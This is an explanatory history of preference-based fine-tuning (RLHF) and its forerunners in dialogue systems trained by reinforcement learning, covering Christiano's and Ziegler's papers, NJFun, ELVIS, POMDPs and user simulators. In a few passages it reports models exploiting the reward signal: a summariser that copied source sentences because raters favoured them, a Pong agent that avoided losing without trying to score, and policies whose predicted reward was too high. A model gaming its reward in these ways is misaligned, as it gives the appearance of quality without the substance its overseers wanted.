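# Learning from human feedback before 2017: forerunners of preference-based fine-tuning in dialogue systems and affective computing

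## What preference-based fine-tuning is and what counts as a precursor

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts an already trained language model using people's judgements of its output. Most researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its initial training, a language model continues text in the manner of its training documents, which is often not what someone asking a question wants. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers fit a scoring formula to many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

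Two papers, from 2017 and 2019, gave preference-based fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its usual form, but most of its ingredients are older. From the late 1990s on, researchers trained telephone dialogue systems on measures of how well a call had gone, wrote programs that simulated callers to train them with, and investigated whether a smile or a frown could serve as a training signal. Whether a given piece of this work is an ancestor of RLHF, an independent discovery or a coincidental resemblance depends on details, so this section first describes the later method.

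### Six terms

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. A telephone service that gives train times can illustrate the vocabulary.

- A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action or word, given the situation. "If the caller has not named a destination, ask for one" is a one-line policy.
- A reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible over time. The service might earn 20 points for the right train and lose 1 point for each question.
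- A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, on the condition that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the state "destination known, day unknown", the action "ask for the day" might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the state as it was.
- Value is the total reward to expect from a state onwards. In the state just described, the service needs 1.25 questions on average before it can earn its 20 points, so the value is 18.75.
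- A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two things is better, without a score for either: "call A went better than call B".
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the original model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the tuned one answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

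"Value" here does not have its moral sense. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complain that the RLHF literature uses the word in both senses, which causes confusion.

### Learning a reward from short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. Their system ran three processes in parallel.

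In the first process, the policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. A reward model, which is a function fitted to human judgements, predicts the reward by estimating how good a person would find the behaviour. In the second process, the software takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". If the answer is "can't tell", the software discards the pair. The third process refits the reward model to all the choices so far, and the first process then uses the updated model.

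The link between choices and rewards is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

With rewards of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to an average of zero. Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person picks B, so the less expected choice changes the model more.

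They assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is clear. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the data, averaged their predictions, and sent people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. They reported that choosing pairs this way made results worse in some tasks.

In the robotics tasks, a person judged a clip of 15 to 60 steps as a whole, without saying which steps were good. The reward model nevertheless returns a number for every step. Fitting it to many overlapping judgements performs credit assignment, which means estimating how much each action contributed to a result known only later. Dialogue researchers had the same problem when a caller rated a whole conversation.

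The method worked well on robots and unevenly on games. In eight robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The human-feedback curves come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Probably the most persuasive demonstration had no benchmark. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a researcher's time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost for an Atari game at about $36 for labels and about $25 for computing.

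"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports an experiment in which all the comparisons were collected at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, so people had to keep judging new ones as the policy changed.

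### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to language. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both papers. The 2019 work started with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters that already wrote fairly fluent English.

A person reads the opening of a text and four possible continuations, and picks the best. The reward model is a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of word probabilities. Its training aims to make the person's pick probable, using the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator instead of two. (The loss as printed in the paper lacks a minus sign.) The policy starts as another copy of GPT-2 and writes two million continuations during training, and the reward model scores each one. The reward model learned from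 at most 60,000 human judgements, so people could have rated only a small fraction of the continuations directly.

The new ingredient was a penalty on the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The original model produces y after x with probability ρ(y|x), the tuned model does so with probability π(y|x), and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the score is 2, β is 0.1, and the tuned model is ten times as likely as the original to produce this continuation. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which reduces the reward to about 1.77. The average of ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the tuned model's own output is the KL divergence, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the text natural and close to the kind that the reward model can assess.

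Fine-tuning for style needed little data. After 5,000 judgements, raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation worked less well. With 60,000 judgements, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had not judged quality as the researchers intended. They add that this kind of training rewards models for exploiting quirks of the rating process, so approval from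 the same pool of raters is weak evidence of quality.

Both teams had reasons to ask for comparisons instead of scores. In the 2017 robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, while in the Atari games neither was consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but found that good raters used the scale differently and that their scores drifted as the model improved. Raters still disagreed when making comparisons. Two raters choosing among the same four cheerful continuations agreed 38% of the time, against 25% for random picks.

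In 2026, preference-based fine-tuning is one training stage among several. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the last of these as the method of choice for reasoning. Some developers now use far fewer human labels, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports doing so with a language model that grades answers against written criteria. But *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a learned reward model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of hired workers. The KL penalty is also used without any human judge, as in *DéjàQ* (2026), where an automatic check supplies a reward of 0 or 1.

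### The parts of the method

Searching for precursors works better one part of preference-based fine-tuning at a time, because an earlier paper can match one part exactly and have nothing to do with the rest.

| Part | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of decisions | Robot movements or game moves, many per second | Words and pieces of words, one after another |
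| A practice partner | A physics simulator or a game emulator | None: each episode is one reply to one opening |
| A reward taken from people | A choice between two clips | A choice among four texts |
| A reward model | A small neural network trained from scratch | A copy of the language model with a new last layer |
| A tie to the original model | None: the policy starts from random settings | The KL penalty |

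The 2019 method fits the first two rows least well. Lambert and colleagues describe text generation as a chain of decisions, with each word or word piece as an action and the text so far as the observation. But they also note that the reward model scores only the finished text and that future rewards are not discounted. In effect, the whole text is a single action with a single reward, and no reply or second turn follows. A dialogue manager, the part of a spoken dialogue system that decides what to say or ask next, has a harder problem, since a badly chosen question early in a call can spoil the rest of it. Dialogue researchers also needed a practice partner that could reply, so they built user simulators. The two later papers used simulated judges in some experiments, but these only picked a winner and never took part in a conversation.

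### What makes earlier work a precursor

Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered the basic approach of learning a reward from people, and named scale as their main contribution. Lambert begins his short history of the field with TAMER, a 2008 method in which a person scores an agent's actions and a model learns to predict the scores. The question is therefore usually how earlier work relates to later work, and three relations are worth distinguishing.

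Documented descent means that the later authors used the earlier work. The best evidence is a statement tied to a particular part of the method. For example, Ziegler and colleagues write that they ask people to pick the best option "following" the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who in turn write that their way of collecting judgements closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Shared code, or an author's own account of where an idea came from, would also suffice. An entry in a long list of related work is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the authors knew of a paper by the time they published, and they may have found it after finishing the experiments.

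Independent discovery means that the later authors reached the same idea without the earlier work. Showing this requires a match in the mechanism itself and some reason to think that the later authors did not get the idea from the earlier work. Near-simultaneous publication is a good reason. In 2019, for example, Florian Böhm and colleagues also learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations and trained on it, and Ziegler and colleagues describe this as concurrent work. When papers are years apart, a missing citation doesn't prove independence, because people also learn of ideas through talks, textbooks and colleagues who change jobs. Nor does a topic's absence from the later literature show that the field's founders hadn't read about it. Lambert and colleagues observe that writing on RLHF rarely discusses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour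 and is closely related to fitting a reward model, yet the 2017 paper does cite it.

Two works merely resemble each other when they look alike but have no stronger connection. Elo ratings, for example, turn differences in chess players' scores into chances of winning, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and Christiano and colleagues draw the comparison themselves. But nobody trains a chess player to maximise an Elo prediction, so the similarity is limited to the formula. Many resemblances come from shared sources. As Lambert and colleagues recount, the word "reward" comes from the psychology of animal learning, the equations for value from control theory of the 1950s, and the measurement of preferences from philosophy and economics. Two groups that both wrote down an MDP may have learned from the same textbooks, so a shared MDP is poor evidence that one work descends from the other. An unusual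 shared detail, such as a penalty for drifting from a particular earlier model, is much better evidence.

### Two research communities

Spoken dialogue systems are programs that talk to people to get something done, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant. Research on training them with reinforcement learning took shape at AT&T Labs in New Jersey, where Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed in 1997 to treat the choice of the next question as a Markov decision process (MDP). During the 2000s the main European centres were Cambridge, Edinburgh and, in France, the engineering school Supélec in Metz and the laboratories of the telephone company Orange. Steve Young led the work at Cambridge. These groups published mostly at speech conferences such as Interspeech and, from 2000, at the SIGdial meetings on discourse and dialogue. People who trained game-playing agents mostly published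 elsewhere, but the two groups had some contact. Olivier Pietquin, who had worked on dialogue in Metz, read a draft of the 2017 paper.

Affective computing is research on computers that detect, respond to or express emotion. Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab named the field in a 1995 technical report and set out its programme in a 1997 book. The field drew on psychology and signal processing as much as on machine learning, and much of the work was on recognising emotion from faces, voices and skin sensors. Its first international conference met in Beijing in 2005, and a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, followed in 2010. A smaller line of work used emotional expressions as rewards. Natasha Jaques, whose papers Ziegler and colleagues followed for the KL penalty, was a doctoral student in Picard's group.

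## Conversation as a decision problem with a reward

Until the late 1990s, specialists wrote the policies of telephone dialogue systems by hand, which meant guessing how callers and the speech recogniser would behave. An open question such as "How may I help you?" lets a caller ask for everything at once, but the recogniser makes more mistakes on free speech. Narrow questions get short answers that are easier to recognise, but the call needs more of them. Teams compared versions on real callers, but each version needed its own set of calls, so they rarely compared more than a handful.

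### A price for every turn

Between 1997 and 2000, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert published a way to compute the policy instead. Lemon and Pietquin's review *Machine Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2007) credits them as the first to model a conversation between a person and a machine as a Markov decision process (MDP). Their example was a system that has to get a date from a caller. The state is what the system has recorded so far: nothing, a day, a month or both. The system can ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for the whole date in one question, or end the call. The next state depends on the caller's answer and the speech recogniser's output, so the same question can lead to different states with different probabilities.

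They wrote the objective as a cost to minimise, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost is a weighted sum of the number of exchanges, the number of wrong values and the number of values still missing at the end. If the weight on missing values is too low, the policy with the lowest cost is to hang up at once. Otherwise, the best policy depends on the recogniser's error rates. Suppose each of the two values is wrong 30% of the time after one open question and 10% of the time after two narrow ones. The narrow questions then avoid 0.4 errors per call on average but take one extra exchange, so they are worth asking if the weight on a wrong value is more than 2.5 times the weight on an exchange.

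Levin and her colleagues' larger experiment was a travel-planning system. Walker (2000) recounts in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* that a simulated traveller exchanged meanings with the system instead of speech, and that the system learned to wait until it had many of the traveller's requirements before searching the flight database. Levin and her colleagues left the choice of objective to the system's designer.

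The size of the turn penalty can determine which policy is best. Suppose success earns 20 points and each turn subtracts 1. A system that acts on what it heard without confirming succeeds 70% of the time in one turn, so it averages 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13 points. A system that confirms first succeeds 90% of the time but takes three turns, so it averages 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15. With the same callers and recogniser, a penalty of 2 points per turn gives both policies 12, and a penalty of 3 makes skipping confirmation better, with 11 points against 9. Confirming is better only while the penalty per turn is less than a tenth of the reward for success, and call logs don't show how much a turn matters to a caller.

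### Walker's email system

Marilyn Walker, also at AT&T, had recognized this difficulty by 1993, when, by her account, she became the first to propose reinforcement learning for dialogue. She argued then that the missing piece was a way to score a finished conversation. (Her claim is compatible with the credit Lemon and Pietquin give Levin and her colleagues, who supplied the MDP.) She thought the simple measures were inadequate. Making callers confirm every utterance lowers their satisfaction without a matching gain in completed tasks, so more effort does not always bring more success. Satisfaction alone does not measure whether the caller got anything done. In 1996, Alan Biermann and Philip Long planned a programming tutor with a more unusual reward, the student's response time, on the theory that a slow response meant a heavy mental load.

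In the 2000 paper, Walker tested her own approach on ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. The system had to learn whether it or the caller should lead the conversation, how to summarise a folder, and what to do when several messages matched a request. With 18 states, there were 2 × 3¹² possible policies, or 1,062,882. The reward came from a formula fitted to callers' questionnaires, which predicted satisfaction from measurements such as recognition accuracy and reported task completion.

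Seventy-three people made 219 training calls while ELVIS chose at random among its options. Six new people then made 18 calls to a version with a fixed policy, which led the conversation, gave short summaries and started reading the first matching message without asking. Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The average call also grew from 312 to 369 seconds, and callers took 25.8 turns instead of 20. A designer who penalized turns heavily might have rejected the policy that callers liked better.

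Six test callers are very few. Some of the gain can also be explained without an elaborate method, because the training calls in which ELVIS led already averaged 28.9, against 25.0 for the others. Walker concedes that ordinary experiments could have compared the strategies in a space this small. Her most useful observation is that if she had rewarded task completion, learning would have shown no difference between the strategies, because people could complete the tasks with any version of ELVIS.

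### NJFun

Walker's next project, NJFun, with Satinder Singh, Diane Litman and Michael Kearns, rewarded exactly that. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. The service searched a database by type of activity, place and time of day, and asked for each of these at most twice.

The designers fixed every decision that had an obvious answer, such as greeting the caller first, and left two kinds undecided. The first was how to ask for information. NJFun could play an open prompt ("Please give me more information") or a directive one ("Please say the name of the town or city that you are interested in"), and it could restrict the recogniser to the expected answer or let it accept extra information. The second was whether to confirm a value ("Did you say you want to go in the morning?") or move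 on.

The state used for learning had seven features. They recorded whether the greeting was over, which item NJFun was working on, how confident the recogniser was or whether the caller had confirmed, whether NJFun had a value for the item, how many times it had asked, which recognition grammar it had used, and whether there had been trouble earlier. In one typical state, NJFun had obtained a town on its first attempt, with medium confidence and an unrestricted grammar, and there had been no earlier trouble. The state did not record which town it was. Only 62 combinations of feature values could occur. In 42 of them, called choice-states, NJFun had two permitted actions, so there were 2⁴² possible policies, about 4.4 trillion.

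The training version flipped a fair coin in every choice-state to guarantee data on both actions. Callers would have found absurd options intolerable, so the designers worded the prompts to make any sequence of coin flips produce a sensible conversation in which the caller could still finish the task. Fifty-four AT&T employees from outside the project called from their office phones with up to six assigned tasks each, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. They completed 311 calls. The first coin flip gave 155 of these calls the directive greeting and 156 the open one.

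Singh and colleagues then built an MDP from the logs by counting. If NJFun had confirmed a value 20 times in some state and callers had answered "yes" 15 times, the estimated probability of reaching the "confirmed" state would be 0.75. The value Q of taking action a in state s follows from the values of the states it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, P is the estimated probability of moving to state s′, the sum covers all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Suppose confirming leads 60% of the time to a state worth 0.5 and otherwise to one worth −0.2. With no immediate reward, the value of confirming is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22. A computer repeats the calculation for all states until the values stop changing, and the learned policy takes the action with the highest value in each state. Because the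 reward was zero until the end of the call, this calculation also assigns credit to earlier actions. An early prompt has a high value if calls tend to go well from the states it leads to.

At the end of every call, NJFun asked the caller to rate it "good", "so-so" or "bad". Singh and colleagues describe this step as asking the user to provide a reward, but they trained the system on a different reward, which was +1 if the database search used exactly the activity, place and time in the assigned task, and −1 otherwise. A program could compute this from the logs because the researchers knew which task each caller was attempting. The reward also gave the number of turns zero weight, which avoided a debate over how heavily to penalize long calls.

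The learned policy opens with "How may I help you?" and becomes more directive when it has to ask again. It mostly confirms values recognised with low confidence, and the confidence threshold differs between activity, place and time. Twenty-one new callers tried it in 124 calls, and the share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%. Callers also repeated their verdict in a web survey and answered further questions. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

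| Measure | Range | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the database search | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Verdict: good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
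| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

One training call shows how the first two measures differ. A caller wanted a historic site in Stanhope, but the recogniser returned "zoo". After several more questions, NJFun had the right activity and time but no town, so it offered historic sites from all over New Jersey. The call scores −1 as the reward but 2 out of 3 with partial credit, because nothing in the search was wrong. The caller rated it "bad".

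All the measures that the researchers computed from the logs improved, but callers' own reports did not change significantly. The improvement in the reward narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level. Callers' ratings also moved towards the middle, with fewer very good and very bad ones, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation. NJFun seems to have got better at its task without callers liking it more, although a test with 21 callers could not have detected a small change in satisfaction. Singh and colleagues listed using a learned reward function as future work.

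The gain was also uneven. On the first two tasks, when people were new to the service, completion fell from 66% to 55%, though this may have been due to chance. On the last four, it rose from 46% to 69%. Most of the training data came from people who had already made a couple of calls, so the policy may have suited experienced callers better.

Singh and colleagues also used the 311 training calls to compare the learned policy with five standard hand-designed ones. Because the training version chose at random, a few calls happened to match any given policy throughout, and the average reward in those calls estimates the policy's performance. Twelve calls matched the learned policy and averaged 0.67. The best hand-designed policy, which always asks open questions and always confirms, averaged 0.27 in 11 calls, and the other four averaged below zero.

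This overstates the learned policy's performance, because those twelve calls had helped to select it. The MDP predicted an average reward of 0.534, but with new callers the policy earned 0.274, about the same as the best hand-designed policy in its 11 calls. The model still had some predictive value. For 1,000 random policies, its predictions correlated at 0.31 with the averages from matching calls, and at 0.5 for policies with more than ten such calls. But searching trillions of policies for the highest prediction tends to find one whose prediction is too high, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Training a language model against a reward model carries the same risk.

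### Planning with doubtful hearing

NJFun treated its state as known, although the recogniser might have misheard the town. The policy could use the confidence feature to be more careful, but once a caller had repeated an answer, the state kept little information about the earlier attempt. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this uncertainty by assigning a probability to every state the system might be in. Nicholas Roy, Joelle Pineau and Sebastian Thrun applied the idea to a robot's dialogue in 2000, and Jason Williams and Steve Young at Cambridge developed it for spoken dialogue systems from 2005.

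Suppose a caller wants to travel to either Austin or Boston, with equal probability, and the recogniser identifies the city correctly 70% of the time. After it outputs "Austin" once, the probability of Austin is 0.7. If the system asks again and the recogniser independently outputs "Austin" a second time, the probability rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. If the reward is 20 for selling the right ticket and −20 for the wrong one, the expected reward for selling a ticket to Austin is 8 after the first answer and 13.8 after the second. The system can weigh this possible gain against the penalty for an extra turn.

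A POMDP policy must cover every possible distribution of probabilities rather than 62 states, and *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes exact optimisation as computationally intractable. Williams and Young instead planned with a short summary of the probabilities, such as how likely the leading candidate is. But the designer still sets the reward in a POMDP, as in an MDP, so handling errors better did not determine how much reward a turn should earn.

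### Paek's objections

Researchers had promised to replace hand-crafting with optimisation, but much of the hand-crafting had moved into the reward. This was usually a small penalty per turn and a large bonus or penalty at the end of the dialogue. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), Tim Paek of Microsoft Research examined the approach from the point of view of companies that build dialogue systems for customers. He called the reward perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method. He wrote that the system's behaviour depends heavily on the reward values, yet they are "almost always set by intuition, not data".

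He also doubted that a fixed reward could suit everyone. A penalty for each turn makes sense for someone buying an airline ticket, but a caller comparing holiday prices may welcome a long conversation. And he was unsure whether every dialogue has an objective that anyone can specify.

His other main objection was about control. If a customer complains about one odd response after a series of exchanges, a programmer working with hand-written rules can find the rule responsible and change it. With a learned policy, the programmer may have to alter the reward, the states or the transition probabilities, and any of these alterations can affect behaviour elsewhere. Adding one feature to the state means learning the whole policy again. Paek pointed out that developers already preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models in speech recognition, because they could predict what an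 edit would do.

He also thought some of the evidence was weak, because researchers often compared learned policies with hand-written ones by total reward when nobody had tuned the hand-written policies for that reward. For example, he thought researchers should first adjust a hand-set confidence threshold to earn as much reward as possible.

Paek considered reinforcement learning the best hope for automating dialogue management and thought it was already useful for producing a first draft of a policy. He said it was "probably not" ready for practical use, though he thought it could be eventually. He also suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from conversations between people, so that nobody would have to choose the reward values.

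The field could answer some of these objections better than others. In a 2007 review, Lemon and Pietquin listed lower development costs for industry among the attractions of learning. They described methods for learning policies over all of a system's actions instead of a few choices about confirmation. Paek and David Maxwell Chickering had earlier criticized MDPs for ignoring the history of a conversation, and Lemon and Pietquin replied that the designer can put features of the history into the state. For the reward, they pointed to Walker's work on predicting satisfaction from measurements, which replaces the designer's intuition with callers' ratings. The review does not answer the complaint about control.

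Researchers at AT&T addressed that complaint by having a hand-written controller nominate one or more acceptable actions and a learned POMDP policy choose among them. The designer can then guarantee, for instance, that the system always checks a password before opening an account. AT&T Labs used a voice dialler built this way for daily calls. NJFun's designers had followed the same principle by deciding in advance which two prompts made sense in each state.

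Industry mostly avoided the MDP approach. In 2008 Pieraccini, one of its originators, joined Paek in a second critique, *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, which set out what academics needed to know about commercial systems if they wanted to influence them. Orange's *From research to industry* reported that commercial successes were still very rare after about twenty years of research, with examples such as appointment scheduling on the French 1013 telephone service. It named two obstacles that Paek had already identified in 2006: the skill needed to define the states and the difficulty of determining the objective.

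### From two prompts to a whole vocabulary

Preference-based fine-tuning also maximises a reward over a sequence of choices, but each choice has far more options. NJFun had at most two actions in any state. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues tuned, picks from a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word pieces at every step, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of only 20 pieces. The state also contains much more information. Singh and colleagues called a transcript of the entire dialogue an "obvious but impractical" choice of state, because no two calls would share one and counting would be useless. A language model uses the entire text so far, and can do so because a neural network applies what it has learned from one text to similar texts, whereas NJFun's method needed a separate estimate for each of 84 combinations of state and action.

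Random exploration would fail at this scale, since pieces of words drawn at random almost never form a sentence. NJFun's designers made exploration tolerable by writing every prompt themselves. In preference-based fine-tuning, the original language model makes exploration tolerable because it already gives most of its probability to fluent text, and the KL penalty discourages the tuned model from moving far from it. This similarity in function is not evidence that anyone took the idea from dialogue research.

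The size of the action set also determines how much damage a badly chosen reward can do. With the wrong weights, NJFun might have confirmed too often or too rarely, but it would still have used only prompts that a person had written and judged sensible at that point in the call. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser was not limited to prewritten text, and training it on a reward learned from raters led it to copy whole sentences, which the researchers had not intended.

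## Simulated users as training partners

NJFun's designers could manage with 311 calls because they had left only 84 combinations of state and action to learn about. With fewer restrictions, the number of combinations grows quickly. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, Cambridge, 2005) describes a system that had to book a one-way flight using four items: origin, destination, date and time. Each item could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 81 states. In every turn the system could ask for each item, confirm it in one of two ways or leave it out, which gives 256 actions, including hanging up. That makes 20,736 combinations for a fairly simple task.

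Real callers could not supply data on this scale. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, wrote that a research collection typically held on the order of a thousand dialogues, while training a statistical dialogue manager took on the order of ten thousand. Jurčíček, Gašić and colleagues (2011), in *Online adaptation of dialogue systems*, wrote that most algorithms needed millions. Recordings were also limited to what the recorded system did, so collecting more would not have solved the problem. If the system never asked for two items at once, researchers could not learn from the recordings how callers respond to such a question. Researchers also had to choose the states and actions before recording, as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*,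 and a bad choice was hard to correct afterwards.

The usual solution was a user simulator, a program that plays the caller. Researchers fitted it to a small collection of real dialogues and then trained the dialogue manager on as many simulated calls as necessary. Nearly all of these simulators exchanged meanings instead of sounds or words, so researchers did not have to imitate the variety of human speech. "I want to go to London" became a record with three parts: the caller provides information, the item is the destination, and the value is London.

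### From pairs of acts to callers with goals

Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini published the first statistical simulator of this kind in 1997. They adapted the bigram model, which speech recognition systems used to predict each word from the word before it, to predict the caller's next act from the system's last act. If recorded callers who were asked for their destination named one 80% of the time, stayed silent 15% of the time and hung up 5% of the time, the simulator would choose these responses with the same probabilities. Eckert and his colleagues did not fit the model to real dialogues themselves.

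A bigram caller does not remember earlier turns, so it can contradict itself. In an example from the 2006 survey, the simulated caller is flying from New York and, one question later, wants to fly there. Such dialogues were often long, with the caller changing its destination or repeating itself. Levin and her colleagues then ruled out senseless pairs of question and reply. For a question about one item, their revised model needed only the probability that the caller supplies that item and the probabilities that it volunteers one or more others, so a few numbers described how cooperative and forthcoming the caller was. They took some of these numbers from real dialogues and set the rest by common sense. The revised caller could still contradict itself from one turn to the next.

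In work published from 1999, Konrad Scheffler and Steve Young removed the contradictions by giving each simulated caller a fixed goal. They drew every path a call could take as a network. At some junctions the simulator picks the path at random, using probabilities estimated from data, for example whether the caller mumbles something unintelligible. At others the path depends on the goal, for example whether the caller asks which films are showing or when a particular film starts. These simulated callers reached their goals about as often and as quickly as real ones. But somebody had to draw a new network for every application.

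In his 2004 thesis, Olivier Pietquin made Levin's probabilities depend on the caller's goal and on how often the caller had already given each item, without using the networks. Repeating an item could also make the caller more likely to hang up. He chose all the probabilities by hand.

None of these simulators was very lifelike. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) put simulators into situations from recorded calls and compared their responses with what the real caller did next. According to the survey, the better simulators scored around 35% and the bigram model 20%. The scores were low partly because a person could reasonably have answered in several ways. However, simple statistics on whole dialogues were also enough to tell simulated dialogues from real ones.

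### A call with the agenda-based simulator

The simulator that Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced in 2007 needed no recordings. They wanted to train a policy for a tourist information service before any version of the service existed, so they looked for a design with few enough probabilities to set by hand.

The simulated caller's state has two parts, a goal and an agenda. The goal contains constraints (what kind of place the caller wants) and requests (what the caller wants to find out about it). The agenda is a stack, meaning a pile to which the program adds items at the top and from which it also removes them at the top. It holds everything the caller still has to say. Each turn has three steps:

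1. The simulator draws a number *n*, usually a small one, and takes the top *n* items off the agenda. These items are the caller's reply.
2. For each item in the system's response, it puts one new item on top of the agenda, such as an answer or a correction.
3. It deletes duplicates and any questions that the system has already answered.

Schatzmann and his colleagues illustrate this with a call about a bar. The constraints are that it should be a bar, serve beer and be in the centre of town, and the requests are for its name, address and phone number. The agenda therefore starts with three statements, three questions and, at the bottom, a goodbye. When the system asks how it can help, the simulator draws *n* = 2, so the caller asks for a bar that serves beer.

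The system mishears this as a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator responds to the price question by adding the constraint "cheap" to the goal and putting a statement of it on the agenda. Wine conflicts with the goal, so the simulator puts a correction on top of that statement. This time *n* = 1, so the caller only corrects the drink. The system then checks that it should look for a bar serving beer, and the simulator puts a "yes" on top of the agenda. With *n* = 3, the caller says yes, asks for somewhere cheap, and mentions the town centre, which has been on the agenda since the start of the call.

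The system suggests Murphy's on Main Square. This supplies the name and the address, so the simulator deletes those two questions. The phone number and the goodbye take one turn each. The call earns 20 points for success and loses 1 for each of its five exchanges, for a total of 15. A bigram model would be unlikely to produce the delayed answer about price, because the system had just asked about beer.

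The policy practised on 60,000 such calls and stopped improving after about 25,000, at an average of roughly 14 points. Collecting 25,000 real calls would have meant repeating NJFun's data collection 80 times. Forty people then tried the system in 160 dialogues. The recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong, but the system still recommended a suitable place in 145 dialogues, or 90.6%. This is good evidence that a hand-set simulator can produce a usable policy, but the trial didn't test whether that policy was better than a hand-written one. Later work replaced the hand-set numbers with estimates from data. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* describes training the simulator on recorded dialogues. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gasic and colleagues used real users' data to estimate the probabilities that govern the simulator's random choices.

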